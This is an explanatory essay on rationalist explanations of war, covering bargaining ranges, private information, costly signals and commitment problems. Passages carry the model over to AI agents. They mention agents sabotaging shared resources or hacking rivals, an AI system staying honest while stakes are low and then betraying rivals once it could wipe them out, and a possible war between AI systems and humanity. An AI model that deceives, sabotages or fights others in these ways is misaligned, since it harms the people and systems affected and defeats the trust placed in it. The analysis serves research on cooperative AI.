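# Rationalist explanations of war: why agents fight at a loss without wishing each other harm

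## Why costly fighting is a puzzle

The bargaining model of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same territory or throne, and each can accept a division of it or try to take it by force. Fighting kills people, uses up money, and destroys part of what they are fighting over. Political scientists developed the model for states, and scholars of law and economics use a similar one to explain why people go to trial when settling would have saved both sides the legal fees. By the 1960s, Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, was describing most conflicts as bargaining situations. Formal versions of the model followed in the 1980s.

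Most later work starts from the version of the puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon observes that wars recur even though they are costly, and he sorts the usual explanations into three families. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may be rational, weigh the costs for the state as a whole, and still fight. Fearon thinks the first two matter a great deal in practice, but he pursues only the third because, he argues, nobody can say how much of war irrationality explains without first working out what rational sides would do.

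Suppose a war ends with one side holding 60 percent of a province. Both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division before fighting. Economists call such an outcome inefficient ex post, meaning that, in hindsight, everyone involved would have preferred another outcome. This holds even for a victor who thinks the war was worth it, because the victor suffered losses too. Fearon finds wanted wars, which leaders saw as a worthwhile gamble, just as puzzling as unwanted wars, which they stumbled into. Historians often make this distinction and regard only unwanted wars as puzzling.

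Nobody knows before a war how it will end, so the two sides cannot settle by agreeing to its outcome in advance. They have to find a deal that each prefers to the gamble of fighting, and showing that such a deal exists requires a model.

### The model, step by step

Let the thing in dispute be a line from 0 to 1, and let x be the share that goes to side A, so that side B gets 1 − x. A would like x to be 1 and B would like it to be 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both greater than zero and both measured against the value of the prize. (Two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.)

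If both sides are risk-neutral, war is worth p − cA to A, so A accepts any share x of at least p − cA. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B accepts any deal in which its share, 1 − x, is at least that large, which means x is at most p + cB. Every division between p − cA and p + cB is therefore at least as good as war for both sides, and strictly better inside the endpoints. This interval is the bargaining range, and its endpoints are the two sides' reservation values, the worst deals each would accept rather than fight.

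The width of the range is cA + cB, the total that fighting would waste. As long as fighting would waste something, the range contains deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The balance of power, p, determines only where the range lies on the line. If A is stronger, it can insist on more, and B has reason to give it.

In Fearon's illustration, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, and in whole dollars every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The range of acceptable shares, from $30 to $70, is $40 wide because a war would cost the two of them $40 in total.

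The deal need not be fair. If A can impose a division that B can only accept or resist by war, and each side knows the other's options and payoffs (a condition called complete information), A takes $70 and leaves B with $30. B does badly, but $30 is just enough to make it acquiesce, so there is no war.

### What the result needs

Three assumptions carry the argument, and each can fail.

One assumption is that both sides know there is a single true probability of winning, though they may estimate it differently. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Mutual optimism, where the two estimates of winning add up to more than one, shrinks the range of deals both sides appear to prefer to war and can hide it completely. In the $100 example, if both put their chances at 70 percent, each wants at least $50, so only an even split is acceptable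 to both. If both are more confident than that, no division satisfies them. Fearon replies that rational sides know they cannot both be right, so they know some acceptable deal exists even when they cannot see it. Hidden information and the temptation to bluff explain how rational sides could go on disagreeing.

The model also assumes that neither side loves risk, meaning that each likes a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Dislike of risk makes agreement easier, and if both sides dislike it, some agreements are better for both than war even when war has no costs. But if the sides love risk, there may be no such agreement. For example, each side's satisfaction might grow with the square of its share, so that half the money brings only a quarter of the satisfaction of the whole. If war lowers satisfaction by 0.2, on a scale where the whole $100 is worth 1, then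 an even chance of winning it all is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Each side would need a sure $55 or so to match that, which makes about $110 in total, and there is only $100. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

Lastly, the prize has to be divisible. If the $100 is a single ticket that only one person can hold, the only possible outcomes are $0 and $100. Both lie outside the range, and the side that would get nothing prefers to fight. Fearon accepts this reasoning but suspects that few prizes are indivisible in this way, since the side that gets the ticket can usually pay the other something for it.

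### Two answers that miss the question

Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from fighting, explains why war is possible but not why anyone would choose an option that leaves them worse off than the alternatives. It is the most familiar explanation of war in international relations, and Kenneth Waltz gave the classic statement of it in 1959, when he argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. In the $100 example, nothing prevents the players from fighting either, yet both do better by dividing the money.

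The security dilemma, a popular elaboration of the anarchy explanation, also fails to explain why states fight rather than bargain. One state arms to feel safe, its neighbour feels less safe, and the neighbour attacks. Fearon asks why, if the first state foresaw the attack, the two did not strike a bargain to avoid it. If it did not foresee the attack, it miscalculated, which leaves unexplained why talking could not have corrected the mistake. Fearon gives anarchy a narrower role later in his argument, because without an authority, nobody can hold the parties to a deal.

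The other common answer is that states fight when the expected gains exceed the expected costs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, formalized this in the 1980s, arguing that war can be rational if both sides expect more from it than from remaining at peace. In the $100 example, war has a positive expected value of $30 for each player, yet it is still a mistake for both because each could get more from a deal. Suppose A currently holds $10 and B holds $90. A would rather fight than accept the status quo. But B can offer A $35, which A prefers to fighting and which leaves B with $65 instead of the $30 it would expect from war. Even when both sides prefer war to the status quo, an explanation of war therefore has to show why they could not reach a deal that was better for both.

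### Greed and hostility

Each side in the model is greedy and would take the entire prize if it could. Greed doesn't cause a fight here, because a greedy side would rather have its gains without the damage of a war. A side with a hostile preference, or spite, values the other's loss for its own sake and will accept losses of its own to bring it about. In principle, one could tell the two apart by offering each side what it expects to get from a fight, without the damage. A greedy side would accept, but a hostile side might refuse because the damage was part of what it wanted.

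Fearon sets hostility aside at the start, writing that war is inefficient unless states enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". He excludes this case from the model by assuming that the costs cA and cB are positive. A side that enjoyed fighting more than it minded the losses would have a negative cost, and if the two costs added up to less than zero, there would be no bargaining range. Fighting would then not be a puzzle, because it would give the participants what they wanted. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, makes the same distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He defines costly conflict by the agents' own preferences and treats separately conflicts that humans would find terrible but the agents would not mind.

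Spite about the other side's losses, as opposed to pleasure in the fight itself, can narrow the range of acceptable deals without necessarily eliminating it. In the $100 example, suppose A subtracts from its own money every dollar that B ends up with. War is now worth $30 − $30 = 0 to A, and so is an even split, so A's minimum rises from $30 to $50. B, who has no such feelings, would still concede up to $70. Agreement remains possible because a concession also hurts B, which satisfies A's spite. If both sides are equally spiteful, some deal remains unless each would pay more than a dollar to make the other lose a dollar. Finding some ill will in an agent is therefore poor evidence that ill will caused a particular breakdown, meaning an encounter that ended in a fight or without a deal although some deal would have left both sides better off.

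### Three ways to miss a deal that exists

If a range exists and neither side wants the harm, something must keep the two from finding a deal inside it or from agreeing on one. Fearon allows three possibilities:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve (its willingness to bear the costs of fighting) that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them in order to get better terms.
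- Commitment problems: both prefer a certain deal to war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, as can happen when striking first brings an advantage or when power is shifting.
- Issue indivisibility: the prize can go only to one side or the other, and no available outcome lies in the range.

Fearon finds indivisibility less compelling than the other explanations, and in the abstract of his article he refers to "essentially just two mechanisms". Writers on AI have adopted his list nearly unchanged. *Conflict*, in the AI Safety Book textbook, gives power shifts, information problems and indivisibility as reasons why AI agents might fight instead of negotiating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds clashing notions of fairness and incompatible hawkish commitments, and lists malevolent preferences separately. It also says that more intelligent agents need not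 be more peaceful, which follows from Fearon's argument, because skill at getting things done does not automatically bring skill at bargaining.

### Carrying the terms over to AI agents

Software agents do not have armies, so the word "fight" needs a definition that fits them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly opposed goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This covers wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a common resource by its users. The paper distinguishes conflict from failures among agents that share a goal. Three kinds of case show how the terms of the model might apply to software agents.

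| Case | What the sides divide | What p stands for | The cost | The fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked trade | The gain from an exchange | Nothing: the value of walking away replaces the value of war | The lost gain, and delay | Refusing to deal |
| Bidding war | Computing time, or a sales slot | The chance of outbidding the other | Money spent beyond what sharing would have cost | Raising the bid |
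| Sabotage of a shared resource | Use of a server or a data store | The chance of ending up in control of it | Damage, plus effort spent on attack and defence | Disabling, locking or draining it |

Researchers have already described some concrete cases. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that blocks the cars behind it while waiting for a parking space. It would let them pass if they could promise not to take the space. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also mention agents that hack a rival system to limit its resources. In the experiments of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models (the systems behind chatbots) play against each other. In each period an agent chooses "attack" or "do nothing", and the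 game ends as soon as anyone attacks.

Describing AI agents in Fearon's terms does not show that they fight for his reasons, and some of the terms fit badly. Two bidders who agree to split a resource avoid wasting money on bidding against each other, but the seller loses, and Hammond and colleagues class this sort of cooperation in markets as collusion, which is a separate kind of failure. The idea of a cost fits even less well. A state that loses a war has lost something, but an agent in an experiment may have a cost only because its instructions contain a number. Experimenters need to check whether the agent acts on that number before they call the outcome a breakdown. If the agent is pursuing something else, the bargaining range they calculated may not exist for it.

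Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity over a shared pot of resources. He concludes that information failures and commitment problems would be especially likely there. He argues from what scholars know about wars between humans, not from experiments. He also limits the claim to AI systems of roughly human-level power, since strategic models don't apply to people stepping on an anthill. This limit is consistent with the algebra. As p approaches 1 and the stronger side's cost approaches 0, the range does not quite close, but every deal in it leaves the weaker side with almost nothing.

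## Private information, bluffing and costly signals

Two sides can miss a deal that would suit both because neither knows how little the other would accept. But if this ignorance is about to cause a war, both have a reason to ask each other. German leaders in July 1914, for example, could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon concludes that missing information cannot cause a war by itself. Something must also stop the side that has the information from sharing it in a form the other side would believe.

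In Fearon's account, a side usually misrepresents its private information to get better terms, since a side that looks ready to fight gets better offers. Sometimes a side instead hides its strength or intentions, to keep a surprise attack possible or to avoid looking like the aggressor. Research on lawsuits developed similarly. Early studies attributed costly trials to the parties' differing expectations of the verdict, and later ones examined what each party knew about its own case that the other did not.

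### The trade-off between risk and return

Suppose A makes a single demand for a share x of the prize, and B can only accept or fight. Each side wins a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting costs A 0.1. B knows its own cost, cB, and is resolute if that cost is low. A knows only that cB is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4.

B gets 1 − x if it accepts and 0.5 − cB if it fights, so it fights whenever cB is less than x − 0.5. Write A's demand as 0.5 + d. B then fights with probability d/0.4, which leaves A with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and otherwise A gets its demand. On average A receives

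(1 − d/0.4)(0.5 + d) + (d/0.4)(0.4) = 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d².

This is largest at d = 0.15, so A's best demand is 0.65, and B refuses it with probability 0.375.

| A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.400 |

A could guarantee peace by asking for half. It asks for more because most versions of B would concede more, and the extra 0.15 A gets from them outweighs what it loses by fighting the rest. If A knew B's cost of fighting, cB, it would demand exactly 0.5 + cB, B would accept, and they would not fight.

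In his lecture notes *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) stresses that A is not making a mistake when it takes this risk. In his example, the territory is worth $10 billion and A would win a war with probability 0.65, at a cost of $2 billion. B's cost is $1 billion with probability 0.3 and $4 billion with probability 0.7. A can demand $7.5 billion, which either version of B would accept, or the whole territory, which only the low-cost version would fight over. Demanding everything brings A 0.3 × $4.5 billion + 0.7 × $10 billion = $8.35 billion on average, so A does that and accepts a 30 percent chance of war. It would switch to the safe demand if it put the chance of facing the low-cost B above about 45 percent. An observer who saw only the resulting war might say that A had underestimated B, although A had estimated the probabilities correctly.

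Fearon proves the result for a wide class of beliefs about B's cost. Let H(d) be the probability that B's cost is below d, and let h(d) be the density of costs at d, meaning how thickly B's possible costs cluster there. If A raises its demand slightly, it gains the increase with probability 1 − H(d), the chance that B still accepts. It also provokes versions of B whose cost is almost exactly d, and with each of them it loses the difference between its demand and its value for war, which is d + cA. A's best demand balances the two:

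h(d) / (1 − H(d)) = 1 / (d + cA).

Fearon assumes that the left-hand side never falls as d rises, which ensures that there is only one solution. A plays safe only if h(0) is at least 1/cA, so when its own cost is small enough it always takes some risk. (If the solution would give A more than the whole prize, A demands all of it.)

When B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum C, the chance of a fight is (1 − cA/C)/2. In the example, this is (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The chance never exceeds one half, and it falls to zero once A's cost reaches C. It does not depend on the balance of power, p, so a stronger A demands more but does not fight more often, as long as its best demand stays below the whole prize.

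Some uncertainty creates no risk of war. If A knew only that B's cost lay between 0.2 and 0.4, its best demand would be 0.7, and every version of B would accept it. A risks a higher demand only when the extra it could gain from an opponent who looks resolute but would give in is large compared with what a fight would waste.

### Why B's word does not help

B might try to prevent the fight by announcing its own cost of fighting. If A believed any B that claimed a cost of 0.05, A would demand 0.55 and leave B with 0.45. A B whose true cost is 0.3 would rather have 0.45 than the 0.35 it gets from A's usual demand, so it would also claim 0.05. Every other B with a cost above 0.05 would do the same, so A learns nothing from the claim.

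Fearon proves that such announcements, called cheap talk because they carry no penalty and bind nobody, change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. His proof covers every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own) where A does not pick its demand at random. He suspects that the result also holds for random demands, but he could not prove it. The result does not extend to all bargaining. Fearon cites work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a buyer or seller can credibly use cheap talk to show that it is serious about negotiating. Sides that expect many similar disputes may also avoid lying because they want to protect their reputations.

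Russia's warnings in 1914 met the same disbelief. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would talk this way whether or not it meant to fight.

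The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had secretly backed Austria's plans. If that came out, Germany would look like the aggressor to the British public and to the Social Democrats at home. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. According to Fearon, this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for Austria and Germany.

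### Would a better procedure help?

The fights in the example depend on A's right to make one final demand. A mediator or a system of sealed bids might do better, but in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what any such procedure can achieve. In their setting, a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them. The two values vary independently over continuous, overlapping ranges, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider puts in money or someone takes part against their own interest.

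The reason is roughly that a buyer gains by understating what the object is worth to them and a seller gains by overstating it, so a trading procedure has to reward both for telling the truth. Added up over all the possible pairs of values, these rewards exceed the gains from trade.

The theorem applies only if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap. If the seller's value is between $0 and $40 and the buyer's is between $60 and $100, a fixed price of $50 always works and nobody needs to reveal anything. An even split works the same way in the war example, because half the prize is more than A's war value of 0.4 and at least as much as any version of B expects from fighting. A mediator who could propose only an even split would therefore prevent every fight. War occurs in this example because A has the power to hold out for more, not because of the theorem.

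Hidden information about strength can be harder to overcome. Suppose B may privately know that it would win 80 percent of the time. A strong B won't accept an even split, and A won't want to give most of the prize to a B that may be weak. Software agents buying and selling data or computing time can easily meet the theorem's condition, since the buyer may or may not value the goods more than the seller does. Some trades that would benefit both agents will then fail even if both bargain perfectly. Fearon cites the theorem only in a footnote, for the suggestion that hidden information does more damage when the range of acceptable deals is narrow.

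### Japan and Russia in 1904

A side may want the other to know its strength but be unable to reveal it safely. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. On 4 February, at the imperial council that decided on war, Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than one, which raises the question of why the Russians did not lower theirs.

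Japan's intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how far a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. Only the British, Japan's allies, had a comparable view. The Tsar made no real concessions during a series of proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903. He wasn't eager for a war in Asia, which he saw as a waste of resources in the wrong place, but he thought Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less.

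According to Fearon, almost all historians who have examined the case closely agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. A detailed account of how Japan planned to win might have been more convincing, but it would also have helped Russia prepare, reducing Japan's chance of winning.

Fearon admits that nobody had yet worked out the theory of hiding one's strength in this way. He also raises a difficulty for his own explanation. If secrets about military strength often mattered, leaders who met an unexpectedly firm opponent should have concluded they were more likely to lose than they had thought. Fearon knows of no crisis in which this clearly happened, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Some of the disagreement over strength may therefore come from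 poor reasoning about a complicated question rather than from secrets.

### Proof instead of talk

If B can prove its cost, it no longer needs A to trust its word. Economists showed in the early 1980s that when private information can be proved, all of it can end up being revealed. Suppose that once A knows B's cost, the two split the savings from avoiding a fight equally. B then receives 0.55 − cB/2. If B stays silent and A assumes an average cost of 0.2, B receives 0.45, so every B with a cost below 0.2 does better by proving it. The average cost of those that remain silent is now 0.3, and A offers them only 0.40, so every B with a cost below 0.3 proves it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until A can infer from silence that B has the highest possible cost.

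Unravelling needs the resolute B to gain from being known. When A makes a final demand, it does not. A B that proves its cost is 0.05 faces a demand of 0.55 and keeps 0.45, which is exactly what it could have had by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure when the informed side does not benefit from being fully known, and it finds that the effects of letting that side prove what it knows are hard to predict. The example has at least three equilibria:

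- Nobody proves anything, and the chance of a fight stays at 0.375.
- Every B with a cost below 0.15 proves it, A still demands 0.65 from the others, and nobody fights. B's average payoff stays at about 0.38, and A keeps everything that the fights would have wasted.
- A treats silence as a sign of the highest cost and every B reveals itself. Nobody fights, but B's average payoff falls to 0.30, so B would have been better off if proof had been impossible.

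The Japanese case shows that unravelling can also fail when proof would damage the side that gives it. Clifton describes an agent with two secrets, its overall military strength and a particular technology. Unravelling could work as before if the agent could prove its strength without exposing the technology, but often it cannot.

Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. An agent reveals its secrets only if the other has first committed not to use what it learns and to accept a particular agreement, such as settling the dispute by a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war. He reports a result from his 2022 work with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium, but it doesn't follow that they will choose it. The remedy also solves the information problem by assuming that the agents can make binding commitments. Japan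 could have shown Russia its plans only if Russia had been unable to reinforce its positions afterwards.

AI agents might be better than states at revealing private information credibly, since software can be copied and inspected. Clifton suggests that two agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies examine each other, and have them report only what is needed to reach a bargain, so that the originals keep their other secrets.

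He also gives reasons to doubt that this will always work. An agent's willingness to fight may not be written anywhere in its code, so another agent could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. An agent racing its rivals may not have time to build a more transparent successor. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another well enough to avoid them.

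### Signals that cost something

A resolute side that cannot prove its resolve can still signal it through an action too costly for an irresolute side to copy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to do this. Sinking costs means spending money up front, for example on moving troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next. Tying hands means creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to carry out a threat, for example by making the threat in public so that voters will punish a retreat. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

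Suppose a challenger wants all of a province that a defender holds. The province is worth 1 to a resolute defender and 0.3 to an irresolute one. Either would win a war half the time, and war would cost either one 0.4. A resolute defender would fight if challenged, because it expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from war and would get 0 from giving up the province. An irresolute defender expects 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25 from war, so it would give up the province.

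If the challenger withdraws, the resolute defender gains 0.9 compared with fighting, and the irresolute one gains 0.3 compared with giving in. A sunk cost between 0.3 and 0.9 therefore separates them, because only the resolute defender would accept it to make the challenger withdraw. In general, the signal's cost must be more than the irresolute side would gain by passing for resolute, and less than the resolute side gains when the other side recognizes its resolve.

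Suppose the defender instead ties its hands by making a public threat, and would lose 0.5 by backing down. Even an irresolute defender would then rather fight, for a payoff of −0.25, than back down. Whether it makes the threat depends on how likely the challenger is to press on anyway. If that chance is 0.6, the threat is worth 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.03, so the irresolute defender makes no threat. If the chance is 0.2, the threat is worth 0.19, so the irresolute defender makes it and, one time in five, has to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

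Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. The example suggests why. A sunk cost is gone even if the challenger withdraws immediately, while a leader loses nothing by making a public threat that succeeds. But a leader who has made retreat worse than war has to fight if the threat fails. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when challenged.

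### Mobilization does both

Military moves such as mobilizing troops both sink costs and tie a state's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whether or not it fights, and that the troops also improve its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

In his model, a defender chooses how much to mobilize, and a challenger then decides whether to mobilize in return. The defender can give up or resist, and if it resists, the challenger can attack or back down. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

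When the challenger's cost of fighting is high, at 0.35, the defender mobilizes only 0.07. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.33 stay out. The rest mobilize 0.33, and the defender gives up the territory without a fight. Those who value it between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the defender resisted. They make up about 13 percent of the challengers who mobilize, too few for the defender to risk resisting.

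When fighting costs the challenger only 0.01, the defender mobilizes 0.25 and bluffing is no longer worthwhile. Challengers with values below 0.36 stay out, and those above 0.55 mobilize so heavily that the defender gives in. Those in between go to war because they would rather fight than mobilize that heavily. The overall chance of war is 19 percent, rising to 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized.

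Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, unlike in Fearon's, because mobilizing a large force is expensive even when it works. A resolute leader who makes public threats can raise the penalty for retreat as high as they like and never incur it, but one who mobilizes troops has to limit their number, and an irresolute rival may be able to mobilize as many. Heavy mobilization is also not a reliable sign of coming war in Slantchev's model, since the largest build-ups often persuade the other side to give in.

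### Do people respond to costly signals?

This is hard to measure in historical crises because a costly signal usually arrives together with other signals and events. Quek (2016) tested the idea in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, using games played for money online and in a laboratory. He randomly gave some senders high resolve, and they were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw the costly signal, even though the cost was high enough that only resolute senders should have paid it. Free threats deterred 51 percent of the people who received one online and 56 percent in the laboratory, more than the theory predicts.

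Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, then asked whether larger costs make a difference. He added two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs fall due over time whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender pays reducible costs now and recovers them by carrying out the threat, as when a state buys equipment it would need in a war anyway.

Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 and randomly assigned each to one kind of signal and one level of cost. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

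| Kind of signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Threats backed by high sunk costs or tightly tied hands were more credible than free ones. Low costs did not increase credibility, and the small declines at cost 2 could be due to chance. For installment costs, the difference in credibility between a free signal and a very costly one was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step.

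The participants had no stake in the answer and judged two unnamed countries from outside, so the experiment shows how people rate a threat, not whether they would give in to one. Comparisons between rows are also unreliable, because the four signals' average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45 even when the cost is 0. The wording alone seems to have moved the ratings by more than a point, about as much as raising a sunk cost from 2 to 10.

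Outside the laboratory, the evidence on tying hands is mixed. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that leaders' fear of punishment at home was crucial in any of them.

### Fees and deposits for software agents

For a software agent, the simplest sunk cost would be a fee that it burns, for instance by destroying some of its computing credits in view of the other agent. It could tie its hands by leaving a deposit with a third party, to be lost if it accepts terms it had said it would refuse. Inspectable code would be a form of proof, and if the other agent could read the first one's willingness to fight from that code, the fee would be unnecessary.

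A burned fee would not help in the game where A makes one final demand. If a group of Bs all pay the fee, A knows who is in the group and will demand at least as much as the group's most resolute member would accept. That member ends up with no more than its value for fighting, minus the fee, and would have done better not to pay. The same reasoning then applies to the next most resolute member, and so on until nobody pays. A fee can work only where being recognized as resolute brings a gain, as it does for the defender that keeps its whole province.

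A deposit would change the outcome without revealing B's cost of fighting. Suppose B deposits 0.5 and forfeits it if it accepts less than half of the prize. Every version of B would now rather fight than take less than half, so A does best to demand exactly half, and there is no fight. B would want to make this deposit whether it was resolute or irresolute, so A learns nothing from it. But if A had made a similar deposit, forfeited if it accepted less than 0.6, no division would satisfy both, and they would fight.

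Both devices also depend on the agent caring about what it stands to lose. An experimenter can check this by varying the fee and seeing whether the agent is less willing to pay when it is larger. Under the model, fights caused by hidden information should stop if A learns B's true cost before making its demand and nothing else changes. If they continue, they have some other cause.

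## Deals that cannot be enforced

Two sides can fight even when neither has anything to hide. Powell (2006) gives two pieces of evidence for this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. First, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve. Second, Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after its leaders became surer of Hitler's aims and concluded that they could not satisfy him. If hidden information had been the only obstacle, Britain should have offered him a deal he would accept once it knew what he wanted, since a deal would have avoided the losses of fighting.

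Two sides may fail to reach a peaceful deal because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon traces such commitment problems to first-strike advantages, shifting power, and disputes over things that are themselves sources of power.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise peace, because each would gain by breaking his word.

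States face the same problem if attacking improves their odds enough. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. If both attack at once, the odds are even. If both wait, they split the prize equally. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.55 |
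| A strikes | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 0.35 each. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65, but no such split can hold, because A refrains from striking only if it gets at least 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. B also needs at least 0.55, which leaves A with at most 0.45.

In general, let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if it strikes second. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B keeps it only if A's share is at most ps + cB. No share meets both conditions when

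pf − ps > cA + cB.

In the example, striking first raises A's odds by 0.4, and the two sides' costs add up to only 0.3.

When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, their promises are often credible because each can punish the other for breaking one. Fearon points out that this fails when the victim may not survive to punish anyone. A longer future can even make betrayal more tempting, since the winner enjoys the whole prize for longer. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä sees a similar weakness in relying on an AI system's reputation. A system that plans far ahead has reason to be honest while the stakes are low, even if it would betray its rivals once it could wipe them out.

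An attacker's advantage causes this problem only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. If attacking merely costs less than defending, Fearon finds that the range of workable deals narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes less attractive to states that care most about survival, and the range can widen.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July, and the issue became urgent only late in the crisis. He thinks these advantages more plausibly make other causes of war more dangerous, by narrowing the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If A's odds in the example were 0.6 when striking first and 0.4 when striking second,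 that range would include only splits giving A between 0.45 and 0.55, so a modest bluff or misjudgement could lead to war.

### A rival that is growing stronger

Preventive war, which a declining side starts before its rival becomes stronger, seems to be more common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

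Suppose A and B have one unit to divide in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the winner of a war in the first period gets both units. If they fight in the first period, B expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 and A expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Any deal worth between 1.3 and 1.5 to B would therefore be better for both than fighting then.

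Even if A gives B the whole first unit, B needs another 0.3 from the second. But by then war is worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A can demand the whole second unit. B gets at most 1.0 by waiting, so it attacks. A would promise B 0.3 of the second unit to avoid the attack, but both know that A would not keep the promise.

Fearon notes that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, it might not need to fight now. In this example, B would still need to fight now even if it could make that commitment. A can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war in the second period, so it would concede at most 0.2, and B's total would be 1.2.

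B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. The United States had reason to fear the bargaining power that Iraq would gain by controlling much of the world's oil, though it had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion.

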